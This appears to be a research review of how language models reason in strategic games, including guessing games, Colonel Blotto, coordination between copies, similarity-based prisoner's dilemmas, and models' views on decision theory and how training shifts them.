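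Kim interprets the lower guesses as a sign of self-awareness, and concludes that models rank themselves as more rational than other AI models, and other AI models as more rational than humans. The evidence for ranking other AI models above humans is much stronger. Kim leaves out two of the 23 models that adjusted, because their median guess was higher against models "like you" than against other AI models. Averaged over the remaining 21, the median guess was 15.6 points lower against other AI models than against humans, and only another 1.2 points lower against models "like you". A model could also guess 0 because it associates AI with textbook rationality. And guessing 0 doesn't show that a model links its choice to a copy's. If all the players were exact copies that made the same choice, they would tie whatever number they picked, so 50 would do as well as 0.

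In other experiments, language models also reasoned a step or two further than people. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2024 study by Kader and Lee that repeated Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games and found that models trained to reason took about three steps, while people took fewer than two. They also describe CHBench, a 2025 benchmark that fits level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices. It stops at level 4 because higher levels don't improve the fit.

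### One model family in 360 versions

Teo studied a single older family, Qwen 2.5 from 2024, in much more detail. The experiment covered 360 conditions, combining six model sizes, five levels of output randomness, two degrees of compression, three wordings of the prompt, and versions with and without training to follow instructions. In each condition, the model played a repeated game about contributing to a shared pot. Teo also ran the guessing game.

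In the guessing game, each model's answers were concentrated on one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses form several clusters because people reason to different depths. Making a model's output more random only spread its answers around the same number. Mixing different versions of the models came closer to the human spread, which suggests that simulating a human population requires a variety of models.

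Teo concludes that these models are "static" level-k players, meaning that each model recalls a level for a type of game and keeps it, and that the model's size determines the level. The guesses give this only limited support. They fell with model size only after Teo set aside two of the six sizes, and the remaining four would line up in that order by chance one time in 24. The largest model guessed 44.44 every time, which is two steps down from 100 and doesn't match any level that starts from 50. One of the smaller models guessed about 0.9, 44.5 or 39.2 depending on how heavily its weights had been compressed, which is hard to reconcile with a stable level.

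The repeated game supports the "static" part better. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in the pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor 0.6. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it generally kept contributing even in a known final round.

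Teo acknowledges that newer models did stop cooperating in the last round in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compared 25 models in 38 games. It also found a 48-fold difference between the most and least cooperative models, so we can infer little about other model families from results for one.

### A contest with people

In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide a fixed budget over several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran a version in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Entries closed in November 2025. In the final tournament, 207 people and 207 entries from language models all played each other.

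The obvious plan is to split the trips evenly, which gives 11 to most states. A player who expects this can abandon one state and win the others by a trip or so. Someone who expects that can abandon two, and so on up to four. Abandoning a fifth would leave too few states to win. Dagaev and colleagues therefore measured a plan's level by how many states received more than 11 trips:

| Plan | People | Language models |
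| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly even split (level 0) | 7% | 27% |
| Focus on five states (level 4) | 48% | 19% |

People took all of the top ten places. The best human plan scored 357 points out of a possible 413, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 averaged 291 and GPT-5 averaged 277. Those three still scored far above the average over all entries, which in such a tournament must be 206.5. The weaker models lowered the group's average. Many plans relied on the same few numbers, and 43% of the trip counts that models assigned to states ended in 1.

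The result is about 2025 models and a fairly select group of people, who volunteered after seeing the contest on YouTube or the researchers' social media. It's also not clear that the measure captures reasoning. A player could focus on five states because five is a bare majority, without thinking through the earlier steps.

### Remembering famous games

Researchers have published results from the guessing game for three decades, and a language model's training data probably includes many of them. Guesses of 33, 22 and 0 all appear in those publications. A model that produces one of these numbers may be reproducing an answer from its training data, so its guess can't show how deeply it reasoned.

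Zhang and Sarkar cite two experiments from 2026. Nie and coauthors replaced well-known games with games that had randomly generated payoffs, and models did much worse. Georgousis and coauthors changed the payoffs of familiar games, and models kept playing the usual strategy even though it was no longer an equilibrium.

The objection is strongest against Kim and Teo's guessing-game results, because they used the famous version of the game. It is weaker against the results from Ring 11–20, a new game in which the correct choices vary irregularly. Three of the models chose correctly 71% to 87% of the time when they knew the opponent's level, and they could not have learned to request 18 at level 4 from the original 11–20 game.

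Recall spoils a measurement of reasoning, but it is a good way to predict other players. A model that recalls what people usually guess has the same advantage as the *Spektrum* reader who nearly won after first running the game in a newsgroup.

### Matching a copy's choice, or avoiding it

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models that had to match the answer of another copy of themselves succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. Both matched more often when they were trying to than when they simply picked an answer.

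When the models had to match on a letter, half of their answers were "e", the most common letter in English, although it was only the fifth most popular choice when they picked freely. A level-k player that started from the models' free choices would have stuck with the most popular letter. Looking for an answer that stands out as a meeting point is closer to team reasoning.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models often coordinate as well as people or better by using focal points. Coordination between different models is harder. In an informal test called *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, five models from 2025 tried to match each other on 75 prompts. They did well on prompts such as "A capital in Europe", where "Paris" was the natural answer, and worse on open-ended ones. GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the other four models.

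The same similarity is a disadvantage when copies need to choose differently. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested this with versions of matching pennies in which one player should choose each action half the time, so two independent copies in that role should agree half the time. When the models reasoned but had no source of random numbers, copies agreed at least 83% of the time, with one exception. Reasoning can make copies more alike. Copies of Qwen3.8 27B, a 2026 model, agreed 60% to 77% of the time when they answered immediately and 99% of the time when they reasoned first.

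A source of random numbers brought agreement down to about half for some models, as Hofstadter's die would. But copies of Gemma 4 31B still agreed 93% and 98% of the time in two of the three games, so random numbers only help if the model uses them.

An evidential reasoner needs more than high agreement between copies to justify giving in the dilemma. Suppose a model takes 99% of the time. Two copies then agree 98% of the time, but if each draws its own random numbers and the 99% rate is known to both, one copy's giving is no evidence about what the other will do. A copy's choice becomes evidence when it is uncertain how often models like it give. If a model assigns equal probability to its kind giving 95% of the time and 5% of the time, the probability that its copy gives is 90.5% if it gives itself and 9.5% if it takes. The difference is 0.81, well above the one-third that giving requires.

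### Dilemmas between similar models

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models act on such a link. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to them, and asked each model ten times at each score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o (released in 2024) defected essentially every time.

Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. They were Gemini 3 Flash, from 2025, and five models from 2026: Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

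The models' written reasoning suggests that the six cooperated because they expected to gain from it. Concern for the total payoff rarely came up, while arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally. Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, while a few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. In the example dilemma, giving is worthwhile above a score of one third under the first assumption, but only above two thirds under the second.

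Other results suggest that the models responded partly to the mention of similarity itself. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that came from random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. A model that judges others to be similar too readily will cooperate with players who defect.

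Kundu and colleagues also mention an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, not on whether it was the same model. The other player's likely conclusion is the right thing to consider, since two copies of a model may choose differently if their prompts differ.

### What models think about copies

A model that fails to cooperate with a copy of itself may still understand the situation. DTBench, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, includes 407 questions with definite answers about copies and reliable predictors. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of mid-2026, answered 98% of them correctly. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40%. Another 130 questions ask what an agent should do, such as whether to take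 one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer.

On such questions, models' answers mostly go against causal reasoning. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test of models from early 2026, found that they all took one box in Newcomb's problem and all chose to smoke in a problem where a gene causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. Causal reasoners also smoke in the second problem, while simple evidential reasoners abstain because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Both of the models' answers fit functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a calculation that its copies and predictors also run. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, each named that theory as correct in all 100 trials.

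Training can change these views. In August 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2, so each got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. The model answered each prompt 16 times. Each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

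This procedure favours defection even though the copies would all gain by cooperating. Suppose 10 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer meets nine cooperators and six defectors and averages 0.2 points, while a defecting answer meets ten cooperators and five defectors and averages 1.33. The gap is the same for any mixture, because changing one answer doesn't change the others. The training therefore rewards answers according to the causal comparison, and cooperation declines until every answer defects and earns zero points.

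The effect carried over to abstract questions. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory. In 18 of 20 trials, it agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, which it had never done before training. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and two changed the other way.

Developers are unlikely to train their models on this exact game, but a similar pressure could arise whenever training scores a model's answers against each other in multiplayer games. Nobody has measured how strong the pressure would be in such training. Kundu and colleagues also report, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and earlier work by Oesterheld and coauthors, that more capable models tend to favour evidential reasoning. The pressure would work against this trend.
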